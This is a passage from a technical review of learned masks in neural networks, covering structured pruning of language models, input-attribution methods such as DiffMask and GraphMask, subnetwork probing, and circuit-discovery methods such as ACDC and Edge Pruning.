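CoFi's objective already went beyond task performance (second row) by also comparing predictions and layers. Bhaskar and colleagues, who based their method on CoFi, kept the comparison of predictions but dropped the comparison of layers. They also gave up efficiency altogether (fourth row), since masking edges takes more memory during training than ordinary structured pruning does.

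The last assumption, which never appears in a formula, is that separate pruning runs need not keep the same parts of the model. Xia and colleagues used CoFi to prune BERT three times in each setting and compared the remaining structures. Some patterns recurred, such as the survival of the second attention layer, but the first attention layer survived on some tasks and disappeared on others. They took this to mean that each dataset has its own best subnetwork. CoFi could succeed even if the three runs disagreed, because any one of the resulting models could be used.

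### Learned masks in 2025 and 2026

CoFi leaves different numbers of heads in different layers, which slows the model down and became a practical problem when the method was scaled to larger models. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, therefore fixed the shape in advance, using separate Lagrangian terms for the numbers of layers, heads and other units. They cut a 7-billion-parameter model to 2.7 billion parameters and matched a similar-sized model trained from scratch, using about 3% of that model's training budget. Pruning used 0.4 billion tokens of text, and the retraining that followed used 50 billion. However, the pruned model's average score over 11 tasks was 56.7, well below the original model's 64.6.

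Retraining on this scale takes a lot of compute, and some recent compression work leaves the weights unchanged. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* describes a method that trains only the gates, on 30 million tokens, which takes about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also replaces the hard concrete distribution with deterministic gates, because the random gates used in training differ from the fixed ones used afterwards. The new gates can exceed 1, so the optimiser can amplify a component as well as remove it.

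LLaMA-7B averaged 66.0% on a set of benchmarks before pruning. With 20% of its heads and MLP units removed, it averaged 64.1% using the new method and 60.0% using hard concrete gates. Part of the new method's gain over hard concrete gates comes from distillation. The pruned model ran 1.36 times faster on a consumer graphics card. Removing half the units made it 2.2 times faster but lowered the average to 56.1%.

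The patterns of zero weights that hardware can skip have also changed since 2020. *SpenseGPT* (2026) notes that chips from Nvidia, AMD and Meta now support a pattern in which two of every four weights are zero, but it still describes acceleration for scattered zeros as limited. In *LEAP*, Mozaffari, Hourri and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, citing new software that speeds up models with scattered zeros when 50% to 60% of the weights are removed. They train a separate gate for every weight of a frozen model.

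Whether training a mask is worth the computation depends on how many weights are removed. Mozaffari and colleagues used 276 hours of processor time to prune half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which then averaged 57.7% on six benchmarks. The best method that prunes layer by layer without training a mask reached 57.5% in minutes. When 60% of the weights were removed, the trained mask had a larger advantage, 54.5% against 50.6%, but both scores were far below the unpruned model's 63.9%.

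Some recent model builders prune without learned masks. To build a compressed model for Polish, *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) ranks heads and units by the size of their activations on sample text, which requires no gradients. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models pruned in a similar way from a larger one and then trained by distillation. The case for training is strongest on difficult tasks, since *CAST* (2025) observes that models pruned without any training often do worse than the originals at complex language understanding and reasoning.

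## Input attribution: being removable is not the same as being unused

While engineers removed parts of networks to save memory and time, other researchers removed parts of inputs to find out why a model gave a particular answer. This is called input attribution, and it scores each part of an input, usually each word, by how much the prediction depends on it. By 2020, it used the same gates and L0 penalty as network compression. A model may use a word even if its answer would have been the same without it, a problem that matters when explaining the answer but can be ignored when compressing a network.

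### Removing words to see what matters

The simplest test is to take a word out and see whether the prediction changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) proposed this as a general method, called erasure, and applied it to words, phrases, single entries of word vectors and units inside the network. If erasing something makes the decision worse, it was important, but if the decision improves, the model was relying on something it should have ignored.

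A stricter version looks for the largest set of words that can be removed without changing the prediction, and treats the rest as the explanation. This confirms that the prediction stays the same without the discarded words, which a low attention weight or a small gradient doesn't guarantee. But a 25-word sentence has about 33 million subsets to check. Removing one word at a time takes less computation but misses words that can substitute for each other, just as Michel and colleagues missed redundant heads when they removed heads one at a time.

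Even a perfect search can mislead. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The models kept their answers on shortened inputs that people found harder than the originals. They attribute this to the models' overconfidence and oversensitivity to small changes in the input. A surviving prediction may therefore reflect how a network behaves on odd fragments rather than what it did with the full sentence. A changed prediction can also mislead, because erasure can produce inputs unlike the training data, which may confuse the classifier (*Discriminative Feature Attributions*, 2023).

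### Models that select their own evidence

One way around this is to build a model that makes its predictions from selected words alone. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together. The first takes the whole text and selects which words to keep. The second predicts the sentiment from only those words, which the paper calls the rationale. Training rewards accurate predictions and favours short rationales made up of phrases instead of scattered words.

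Selecting words blocks the gradient just as sampling gates does. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models of this kind, describes the workaround of Lei and colleagues as REINFORCE-style training, which samples selections at random and makes the successful ones more likely. This works but gives very noisy gradients. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019), Bastings, Aziz and Titov replaced REINFORCE with a close relative of the hard concrete gate, crediting Louizos and colleagues with the inspiration. Their objective also lets the user specify how much text to keep. Titov also co-wrote the head-pruning paper of Voita and colleagues that year.

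A rationale model cannot explain a network that someone else has already trained, and its rationales are not always real evidence for its predictions. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when the selector and the predictor are trained together, the selector can encode the prediction in its choice of words. For instance, it could keep a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. The predictor would learn the code and score well, although neither mark is evidence of sentiment. They proposed training the predictor to estimate the answer from any subset of the input, so that it does not learn a code shared with the selector.

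### DiffMask: predicting what can go

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, applied such gates to an existing model and left its weights alone. (Nicola De Cao is not the Steven Cao of *Low-Complexity Probing*.) Their method, DiffMask, does not search for a mask for each input. It trains a small network to predict the mask from the model's own hidden states, the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer. For a chosen layer ℓ, it works as follows:

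1. Run the model on the input and record its hidden states up to layer ℓ.
2. At each of these layers, a small classifier reads each token's embedding (its input vector) and hidden state and votes to keep the token (1) or drop it (0). The token's gate is the product of the votes, so one vote to drop it is enough.
3. Replace the dropped tokens with a baseline vector b, so that token i becomes z_i x_i + (1 − z_i) b, where x_i is its embedding and z_i its gate.
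4. Run the model again on the masked input and compare the new output with the original one.

De Cao and colleagues replace dropped tokens with a vector b, which they learn along with the classifiers. They rejected the simpler option of multiplying the tokens by zero because it assumes that the zero vector carries no information. A network processes a row of zeros like any other input, so the zeros may change its prediction.

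With y for the original output and ŷ for the output on the masked input, the objective is

minimise the number of tokens kept, subject to D(y‖ŷ) ≤ m,

where D is a divergence such as KL and m is a margin chosen in advance. A Lagrangian turns this into a single loss, the number of tokens kept plus λ (D − m), where the weight λ adjusts itself during training as it does in compression. The gates are hard concrete, with a small change that removes the chance of drawing exactly 1. Only an exact 0 guarantees that nothing about a token gets through, so a token's score is the probability that its gate is not 0.

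The Lagrangian that Wang, Wohlwend and Lei used for compression fixed the size of the network and let its accuracy vary. De Cao and colleagues instead limit how far the output may move and let the number of words kept vary. This is more natural for an explanation, because the number of words a prediction needs is part of what the researcher wants to learn. That number still depends on the margin allowed. They set it at a KL divergence of 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for question answering, both wide enough for a two-way prediction to fall from 90–10 to 50–50.

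### More 8s than 1s

De Cao and colleagues explain the flaw in erasure with a toy task. A small network receives up to ten digits and a query naming two of them, say 8 and 1, and must determine whether there are more 8s than 1s. It gets over 99% of new sequences right.

Suppose a network has to decide whether the sequence 8 3 1 8 5 8 1 contains more 8s than 1s. It answers yes, since there are three 8s and two 1s. An exact search for the smallest sufficient input keeps only a single 8, because one 8 still outnumbers zero 1s. This is wrong as an account of how the network decides. A network that only looked for a single 8 would fail on every sequence with one 8 and two 1s, so this one must have taken all the 8s and 1s into account.

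De Cao and colleagues use the term "hindsight bias" for the error of inferring that a model ignores part of its input because its answer stays the same when that part is removed. The search starts from the finished answer and looks for the smallest part of the input that reproduces it. But the network had to compute the answer, and before counting, it could not identify two of the 8s as unnecessary.

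Predicting the mask from hidden states is meant to remove this advantage. In the toy network, the first layer processes each digit together with the query but separately from the other digits. The classifier that reads its output can therefore recognise an 8 as one of the digits in the query, but it cannot detect other 8s in the sequence. It also has to apply the same rule to every sequence in the training data. If it dropped 8s, it would drop all of them, and if it dropped 1s, the network would answer yes to every sequence containing an 8. The only rule that works for every sequence is to keep all the 8s and 1s and drop the rest.

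DiffMask found this rule. Its classifiers kept everything when they were given only the digits' embeddings, which the network had not yet combined with the query, but kept exactly the digits in the query when they were given the first layer's output. De Cao and colleagues compared each method's scores for the hidden states with the correct scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence with a maximum of about 0.69. The divergence was 0.00 for DiffMask, 0.27 for exact erasure, and 0.18 and 0.24 for two methods that inject noise. It was also 0.27 for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

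### Does the protection hold in a real model?

The toy task suits the method unusually well because the hidden state of a digit cannot contain the answer. In BERT, attention mixes information from the whole text at every layer, so a classifier that reads a late layer may be given the answer in its input. The protection against hindsight should therefore weaken with depth. In a 24-layer BERT trained on SQuAD, the masks from the higher layers removed more than 95% of the tokens and almost always left the prediction unchanged. Masks that keep so few tokens resemble the results of erasure and are weak evidence about which words the lower layers used.

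Predicting the mask with a network, rather than fitting it to each example, changes which words DiffMask keeps. One SQuAD question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage names the hotels and practice grounds of both teams. Erasure keeps little but the answer and discards even the question. A model given only the answer will naturally return it, but this doesn't show how the model picked it out of the passage. When De Cao and colleagues fitted DiffMask's gates to this one example, without the predicting network, the result was much the same as with erasure. The full method also kept the question, the word "practice" in both sentences and the other places that might have been the answer. It dropped a rival hotel only once the predicting network had access to layers 13 to 16.

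A learned baseline can also supply the answer itself. When De Cao and colleagues gated a sentiment model's hidden states and fitted the gates and the baseline to a single sentence, the method masked every hidden state at every layer, because the baseline had become a vector that produced the right answer for that sentence by itself. A baseline shared by thousands of sentences with different answers cannot do this, so a learned baseline is safe only if it is shared across many examples.

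De Cao and colleagues also tested the optimiser alone by switching off the predicting network, fitting gates to one sentence at a time and comparing the results with exact erasure on sentences of up to 25 words. The hard concrete gates found a smallest sufficient set for 33% of the sentences, against 9% for REINFORCE. Across all the sentences, the words they kept matched those of the exact search with an F1 score of 81, against 74 for REINFORCE. Hard concrete gates were the better optimiser, but they still missed the smallest set for about two-thirds of these short sentences.

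With the full method on a 12-layer BERT sentiment model, masking 46% of the input tokens barely changed the F1 score, from 37.9 to 38.3. The variant that masks hidden states could remove 68% of them. The special markers that BERT adds at the start and end of a text are dispensable as inputs, but their hidden states are the most important of all, probably because the model gathers information about the sentence there. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a model like this. De Cao and colleagues decline to test faithfulness against human judgements of which words matter, because people can only say which words they would rely on themselves.

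### GraphMask: gates on edges

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, moved the gates from words to connections. In each layer of a graph neural network, every node combines the messages it receives along its edges. Their method, GraphMask, puts a gate on every message in every layer. A shut gate replaces the message with a learned vector for that layer, because deleting the message would change how many the node receives, and a network can be sensitive to that number even if it doesn't use the message's content.

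A small network predicts each gate from the message and the states of the two nodes it connects. Schlichtkrull and colleagues stress that this network uses only information available to the model at that point. They criticise an earlier method for also giving its predictor access to later layers, which reintroduces hindsight.

They tested this on another counting task, in which a node has 6 to 12 edges of various colours and the network must say whether one colour outnumbers another. The correct explanation contains every edge of the two colours and no others. Precision is the share of kept edges that belong in it, recall is the share of its edges that the method kept, and F1 combines the two:

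| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer (soft mask fitted to each example) | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, gates fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck (predicted soft gates, noise) | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, gates predicted | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

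Comparing the two GraphMask rows is the most direct test of the cure for hindsight bias, since they differ mainly in whether a shared network predicts the gates or the optimiser fits them to each example. All three methods that fit a mask to each example keep almost only correct edges, but they miss about three quarters or more of the correct ones. Predicting the gates is not enough by itself, because the information bottleneck also predicted its gates and did poorly.

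Schlichtkrull and colleagues then examined a three-layer graph network that answers questions by linking mentions of people and places across documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, about half of them in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. When gates were fitted separately to each example, only 0.4% of the kept edges were in the bottom layer and 91% were in the top one. Yet the network depended most on the bottom layer. Dropping all of that layer's edges cut accuracy to 33.1%, while dropping all of the top layer's edges cut it only to 52.0%.

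This evidence is good but slightly weaker than it looks. When the group masked every edge that GraphMask had kept, in all three layers, accuracy was still 45.2%, compared with 33.1% when only the bottom layer was dropped. Part of the fall to 33.1% may therefore come from how the layer was removed rather than from the loss of its information.

Predicted masks also differ from one example to the next. An earlier test had suggested that coreference edges, which link expressions for the same thing, hardly helped. GraphMask kept some of them, but mostly where the two mentions were worded differently. Only 2.3% of the coreference edges it kept joined mentions that a simple text match also linked, compared with 32.4% of all coreference edges. The network was using coreference as a fallback for hard cases, a pattern that an average over the whole dataset can hide.

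### Sparse interventions: back to one mask per task

In the next paper in this line, *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) came closer to what circuit discovery does now. They looked for the units that control a particular grammatical choice in a recurrent language model with 1,300 hidden units. Their gates work the other way round, so a gate of 1 marks a unit to overwrite with a learned value. They trained the gates and values to switch an upcoming verb from singular to plural, or the reverse, by overwriting only a few units. An extra term in the training objective discourages changes to the model's other predictions.

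Overwriting about 5 of the 1,300 units at the subject of the sentence switched the verb in 88.8% of cases. In a second task, overwriting about 6 units switched the pronoun for a person with a given job between "he" and "she" in 95.8% of cases. Overwriting about 3 units at every word switched nearly every verb and pronoun. The masks recovered two number units that earlier researchers had found by testing units one at a time. One appeared in all 25 runs, but the other in only 44%.

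These results show that a few units can control the verb, but not that the model normally uses only those units. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues suspect that the model stores grammatical number elsewhere and that these units only set that memory. Many of the learned values are also close to 1 or −1, the limits of such a unit's output, so the interventions may be more extreme than anything in ordinary use.

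This method has no predicting network and uses one mask and one set of values for all 11,000 training sentences for verbs. Training therefore cannot tailor them to a single sentence, but the mask also cannot vary with the model's input.

### What circuit discovery shares with this work

Masks for circuits have a good deal in common with masks for inputs:

| Feature | Input attribution | Circuit discovery |
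|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | DiffMask, GraphMask (2020) | Cao and colleagues (2021) |
| Target is the model's own output | DiffMask, GraphMask | Conmy and colleagues (2023) |
| Removed parts get a replacement other than zero | Learned vector | Counterfactual activation |
| Gates on edges | GraphMask | Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) |
| Limit on the change in output, with size left free | DiffMask, GraphMask | Not adopted: a fixed penalty or a target size |
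| Mask predicted from hidden states | DiffMask, GraphMask | Not adopted: one fixed mask per task |

Bhaskar and colleagues' method is most like DiffMask in its formula. DiffMask mixes a token with its baseline in the proportions z and 1 − z, and Bhaskar and colleagues mix each edge's normal and counterfactual activations in the same way.

The resemblance does not prove influence, however, and the papers credit other sources. Cao and colleagues cite three methods as models for their search: the L0 method of Louizos and colleagues, movement pruning, and a 2018 method that adapts an image network to new tasks by masking its weights. They do cite Titov, but for a way to measure a probe's complexity. Bhaskar and colleagues credit CoFi and the other pruning work. Neither paper cites DiffMask, GraphMask or the papers on rationales. Conmy and colleagues trace their replacement values to earlier work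 on causal interventions.

The documented links are between input attribution and head pruning. Titov co-wrote the head-pruning paper, one of the two rationale papers and all three masking papers by De Cao and Schlichtkrull. *How do Decisions Emerge* thanks Elena Voita for discussions, and *Sparse Interventions* cites the head-pruning paper as related work. Both lines of work took their gates from Louizos and colleagues. Circuit discovery probably got its masks from the same source, through work on compression, and arrived at frozen weights, edge gates and non-zero replacements separately. Those ideas could have reached it without being cited, but there is no positive evidence that they did.

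The most important step missing from circuit discovery is predicting masks from hidden states. A fixed mask for a whole task avoids the crudest form of hindsight bias, since it cannot keep a particular 8 in one sequence. But the optimiser still has access to the outputs it must reproduce, and it can discard a component that the model uses if the remaining ones happen to give the same answers.

Using a fixed mask also means assuming that the model handles every example in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises the usual workflow for returning one circuit per dataset without checking this. GraphMask's coreference edges are an example of what such a check could find. *MechRL* (2026) objects that researchers have automated circuit discovery "but not amortised" it, because they fit every mask from scratch for a single behaviour.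 It instead trains an agent to remove edges on twelve behaviours, then uses it to find circuits for new ones. This revives the idea of learning a general rule for masking, but now to save the work of a new search. The agent's reward is still faithfulness, the same kind of test that a single 8 passes in the toy task.

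## Subnetwork probing: a property is present if part of the frozen model can perform the task

Learned masks came to circuit discovery through probing, the study of what information a model's activations contain. To find out whether BERT represents parts of speech, for example, a researcher records the vector it computes for each word in a set of sentences, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the word's part of speech from that vector. If the probe does well on new sentences, researchers usually conclude that the model encodes parts of speech.

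### When the probe learns the task itself

That conclusion may be wrong, because a probe can also be accurate by identifying the word from its vector and memorising the word's usual tag during training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary and trained probes to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. They call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

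They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates BERT. A small MLP probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe, which has no hidden layer, reached 97.2% and 71.2%. The MLP was hardly any better at tagging but far better at memorising, so its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and barely lowered accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

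*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but disputes the use of control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so a probe that only memorises would do best on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats high probe accuracy as ambiguous and presents control tasks as the remedy.

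### Removing weights instead of adding a classifier

Cao, Sanh and Rush froze BERT's weights and searched for a subset that performs the task when all the other weights are set to zero. They reasoned that a mask can only remove weights, so it has less capacity than an MLP to learn the task. The method came directly from compression. Sanh and Rush had also written *Movement Pruning*, and Cao worked on the probe as an intern at Hugging Face, the AI company with which Sanh and Rush were affiliated.

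In the standard version, each neuron has a hard concrete gate. BERT has no output for parts of speech, so the probe also needs an output head. For tagging, this is a single linear layer that maps BERT's 768-dimensional vectors to the possible tags. Cao and colleagues trained the gates and the head together on labelled sentences, minimising the prediction error plus the L0 penalty. The alternative MLP probe leaves BERT unpruned and adds a hidden layer between it and the same kind of head.

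They compared the two probes on three tasks:

- Part-of-speech tagging.
- Dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically and labels the relation.
- Named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations.

They also ran both probes on two reset models. One has random weights in its layers but keeps BERT's trained word embeddings, and the other has random embeddings as well. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the reset ones. For reference, the table includes fine-tuning, which trains all of the model's weights. Scores are out of 100.

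| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Entities | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
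| | Fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

On trained BERT, the subnetwork probe beats the MLP on every task, by 10 points in parsing. The abstract also claims lower accuracy on random models, but the subnetwork probe scores lower than the MLP in only three of the six comparisons (both for entities, and parsing with everything reset) and higher in the other three. Five of the six differences are 3 points or less, so the evidence for the claim is mostly the 22-point difference for entities with everything reset.

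The table better supports a narrower claim, that the drop in score from the trained model to a reset one is larger for the subnetwork probe than for the MLP in all six comparisons. In parsing with the layers reset, for example, the drop is 32.6 points against 22.6. But in five of the six, the drop is larger mainly because the subnetwork probe scores higher on trained BERT. The table is therefore good evidence that the subnetwork probe finds abilities the MLP misses, but much weaker evidence that it is less likely to score well when the model lacks them.

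A stronger sparsity penalty helps only up to a point. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 25 lowered the entity score on the fully reset model from 30.8 to 3.4, but it also lowered the score on trained BERT from 87.9 to 72.3. With a weight of 125, the probe tagged words less accurately on trained BERT (84.9) than on BERT with its layers reset (86.1).

### Counting the probe in bits

Cao and colleagues also compared the probes at equal complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to transmit a probe's parameters. They took the idea of measuring a probe in bits from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). A gate is either open or shut, so it takes one bit. An MLP parameter is a real number, and they tried counting it as 1 bit and as 32 bits.

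They varied the subnetwork probe's complexity by letting one gate control anything from a single weight to a whole weight matrix. BERT has 72 such matrices by their count, so the smallest version takes 72 bits. They varied the MLP probe's complexity by limiting the rank of its hidden layer, which is the number of independent directions that can pass through it. Even at rank 1, the MLP has 1,536 parameters.

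The subnetwork probe was more accurate than the MLP at every budget on all three tasks. In tagging and parsing, it did well with only 72 bits, while the MLP's accuracy had already fallen steeply at about 20,000 bits.

The 72 bits don't include the output head. With Universal Dependencies' 17 tags, the tagging head has about 13,000 weights and is a linear probe of the kind that tagged ELMo's vectors with 97% accuracy. Both methods have a head, so the omission doesn't directly favour either, but the comparison is still unfair to the MLP probe at small budgets. A low-rank MLP passes BERT's vector through a bottleneck before the head can use it, whereas deleting the MLP would give the head the full vector and use zero counted bits.

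The masks also show which layers contain the surviving weights. Cao and colleagues used the strongest penalty that kept accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning, then counted the surviving attention weights in each layer. In trained BERT, the weights for tagging were concentrated in the lowest layers, those for parsing higher up and those for entities higher still. When the layers were reset, the surviving weights were spread evenly. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a separate classifier on each layer, and the agreement between two different methods makes the result more credible. The appendix scores imply a weaker penalty for entities than for the other two tasks, so the subnetworks were not equally sparse.

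### ACDC, and three changes to the probe

Conmy and colleagues turned this probe into a circuit finder so that they could compare it with their own algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). ACDC is a greedy search that involves no training. It starts at the model's output and works back towards the input, testing every edge into each node it reaches. To test an edge, it replaces the activation passing along it with the counterfactual one and measures the KL divergence between the full model G and the remaining circuit H. It removes the edge for good if

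KL(G‖H without the edge) − KL(G‖H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the user sets. If τ is 0.05 and the divergence stands at 0.20, an edge that would raise it to 0.23 goes and one that would raise it to 0.30 stays. On Greater-Than, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The search never reconsiders a removal, so its result can depend on the order in which it visits the edges. Runs that kept many edges sometimes took several hours on GPT-2 Small, because ACDC tests edges one at a time. A learned mask adjusts all its gates at once.

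To make subnetwork probing comparable with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues made three changes to it. One was to drop the output head, because ACDC has none and a mask can be trained without one. Their appendix describes the head as an addition that Cao and colleagues trained after the mask, but they actually trained the two together. This let the head adapt to the masked network's output, so removing it is a bigger change than the appendix suggests. GPT-2 completes sentences but does not output parts of speech, so without a head the method can only be used to look for the components behind a behaviour that the model already displays.

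They also replaced the label loss with the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. Their stated reason is again a fair comparison with ACDC, which uses the same measure, but the change also affects what counts as a good mask. Suppose GPT-2 gives the wrong name a probability of 70% on some IOI prompt. Removing the heads that cause this mistake would lower the label loss but raise the KL divergence, because the circuit would no longer make the same mistake as the model.

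Finally, Conmy and colleagues replaced zeros with counterfactual activations. Cao and colleagues had multiplied each weight by its gate, so a shut gate set the weight to zero. Conmy and colleagues observe that zeros are useful in pruning because they make networks more efficient, but are less common in mechanistic interpretability. They moved the gates from the weights to the activations, where each gate mixes a component's normal and counterfactual outputs, as in their version of the gradient score.

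These changes explicitly replaced two practices from compression, setting masked components to zero and training on task labels, though more for comparison than because anyone had shown that these practices gave wrong circuits. Circuit discovery kept the L0 penalty, the preference for the smallest set of components, and masks on nodes. Because the masks were on nodes, Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two surviving nodes as part of the circuit.

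On IOI, the adapted probe recovered the hand-made circuit's edges almost as well as ACDC, scoring 0.82 to ACDC's 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Such scores depend heavily on the replacement values, however. The probe was also somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits in a network with scrambled weights. By the following year, the probe was a standard baseline, and O'Neill and Bui (2024) compared their method with it, ACDC and the gradient score in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*.

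### Testing for modules

At about the same time as Cao and colleagues, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained masks on frozen weights for *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. They wanted to find out whether a network uses different weights for different functions and reuses the same weights when it needs a function twice. Neither paper cites the other, but both cite the 2018 method for masking an image network's weights. Csordás and colleagues made every sampled gate exactly 0 or 1, because a fractional gate could rescale a weight and so change the function they were trying to locate.

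In one experiment, a network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and has to output a + b and c + d. One adder would be enough for both sums. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask for each sum and found that the two masks shared few weights. They then inverted the mask for a + b, which removed the weights it had kept. In a recurrent network, accuracy on a + b fell to 2% while accuracy on c + d stayed at 100%, which showed that the network had learned addition separately for each sum.

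The inverted mask tests whether the rest of the network can do the task without the subnetwork, which a good score from the subnetwork cannot show. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes DiscoGP, which builds this test into training. An extra term in its objective pushes the part of the network outside the mask towards random guesses.

Csordás and colleagues also checked whether masking had changed the network's computation. They masked only the early or only the late layers. If the computation was unchanged, the masked and unmasked layers should still work together. Accuracy fell only slightly in every case except the addition task with a very large network, which may have combined several redundant pathways. In an image classifier, two masks trained for the same task overlapped by 93%. These masks were far more stable than the head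 gates of Nam and colleagues, but the classifier had no dropout, and dropout encourages redundancy.

### Circuit probing: masks for intermediate variables

Subnetwork probing looks for weights that produce a final answer. A researcher may instead suspect that the model computes an intermediate variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tests for such a variable by learning a mask over the neurons of one attention or MLP block in a frozen model, without an output head. Training pulls the block's outputs together when two inputs share a value of the suspected variable and pushes them apart when they don't, with an L0 penalty to keep the mask small.

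To check the result, Lepori and colleagues store one output for each value of the variable and label each new input with the value whose stored output is closest. They then remove the neurons the mask selected and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

Their clearest test used a small transformer trained to compute a² + b modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). The task requires computing a² but not b². Linear and nonlinear probes still decoded b² with 100% accuracy, because anything that identifies b also determines b². Circuit probing scored 54.9% for b², close to chance.

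Chance is 50% here because the numbers come in pairs with the same square. For example, 5 and 108 both give 25. If the block's outputs reflect b itself, a stored output for 5 will match other 5s but not 108s, so about half the answers will be right. Hewitt and Liang described this problem, and here the right answer is known. The mask avoids the problem, while both ordinary probes fail.

The removal test is less reliable on its own. Removing the neurons selected for b² also destroyed the model's performance, even though the model does not use b². Lepori and colleagues therefore treat a removal as evidence only if the mask has first separated the variable's values.

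They also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, with sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". Removing the neurons it found in the attention block of layer 6 made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while removing the same number of random neurons did no harm. In GPT-2 Medium, they found no such circuit for subject–verb agreement. They caution that the method can give evidence that a real model computes something, but not evidence that it doesn't.

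### Looking for abilities the whole model does not show

Training a mask towards a chosen target instead of the model's own output remains useful when the whole model does not display the target behaviour. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for weights that predict the next word from the current word alone, as a table of word pairs would. In a one-billion-parameter model, they found a subnetwork containing 0.17% of the non-embedding weights. Its errors correlated at 0.96 with those of such a table, compared with 0.63 for the full model. Removing bigram subnetworks severely damaged the models' predictions, which suggests that the models use them. The method also found bigram subnetworks in randomly initialised models, though these matched the table less well.

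Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used the original subnetwork probe, including its label loss. They trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese, using sentences in which phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects. They then tested it on sentences where such phrases described the indirect object or the subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup". The whole model correctly translated 47.0% of the indirect-object sentences and 0.0% of the subject sentences. After Kumon and Yanaka trained masks on some of these new sentences, the subnetworks correctly translated 91.4% of the remaining indirect-object sentences and 57.0% of the remaining subject sentences.

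They conclude that the model contained a partial solution that does not show in its normal output. To test whether that solution follows grammar, they erased grammatical information from the activations. Erasing all information about how words group into phrases reduced the indirect-object subnetwork's accuracy almost to zero. Erasing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects did much less damage, so the subnetwork must also rely on something other than the grammatical rule.

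Their reading assumes, following Cao and colleagues, that the mask itself learns little of the task. Training a mask to match the full model's output could not have found the subnetwork for subject sentences, because the full model got all of them wrong. But the masks here learned from correct translations and kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights in each layer, so some of the new ability may have come from training the mask.

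## Edge pruning: keep the optimiser, mask the connections

Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, made the fullest use of compression tools for circuit discovery. It takes its gates and its Lagrangian from CoFi, which came from the same research group (Danqi Chen co-wrote both papers), but drops most of what had served compression. Each gate controls a single edge, the weights stay frozen, and a removed edge takes its counterfactual activation instead of zero.

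The optimiser is worth borrowing because circuit discovery has to choose a small subset from an enormous number of edges, and the alternatives evaluate each edge more or less alone. ACDC's greedy search removes edges one at a time. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of removing each edge while all the others stay in place, so it can miss edges that substitute for each other, just as single removals miss redundant heads. In a learned mask, the gates train together, so as the gate on one of two such edges closes, the loss begins to push the other gate open.

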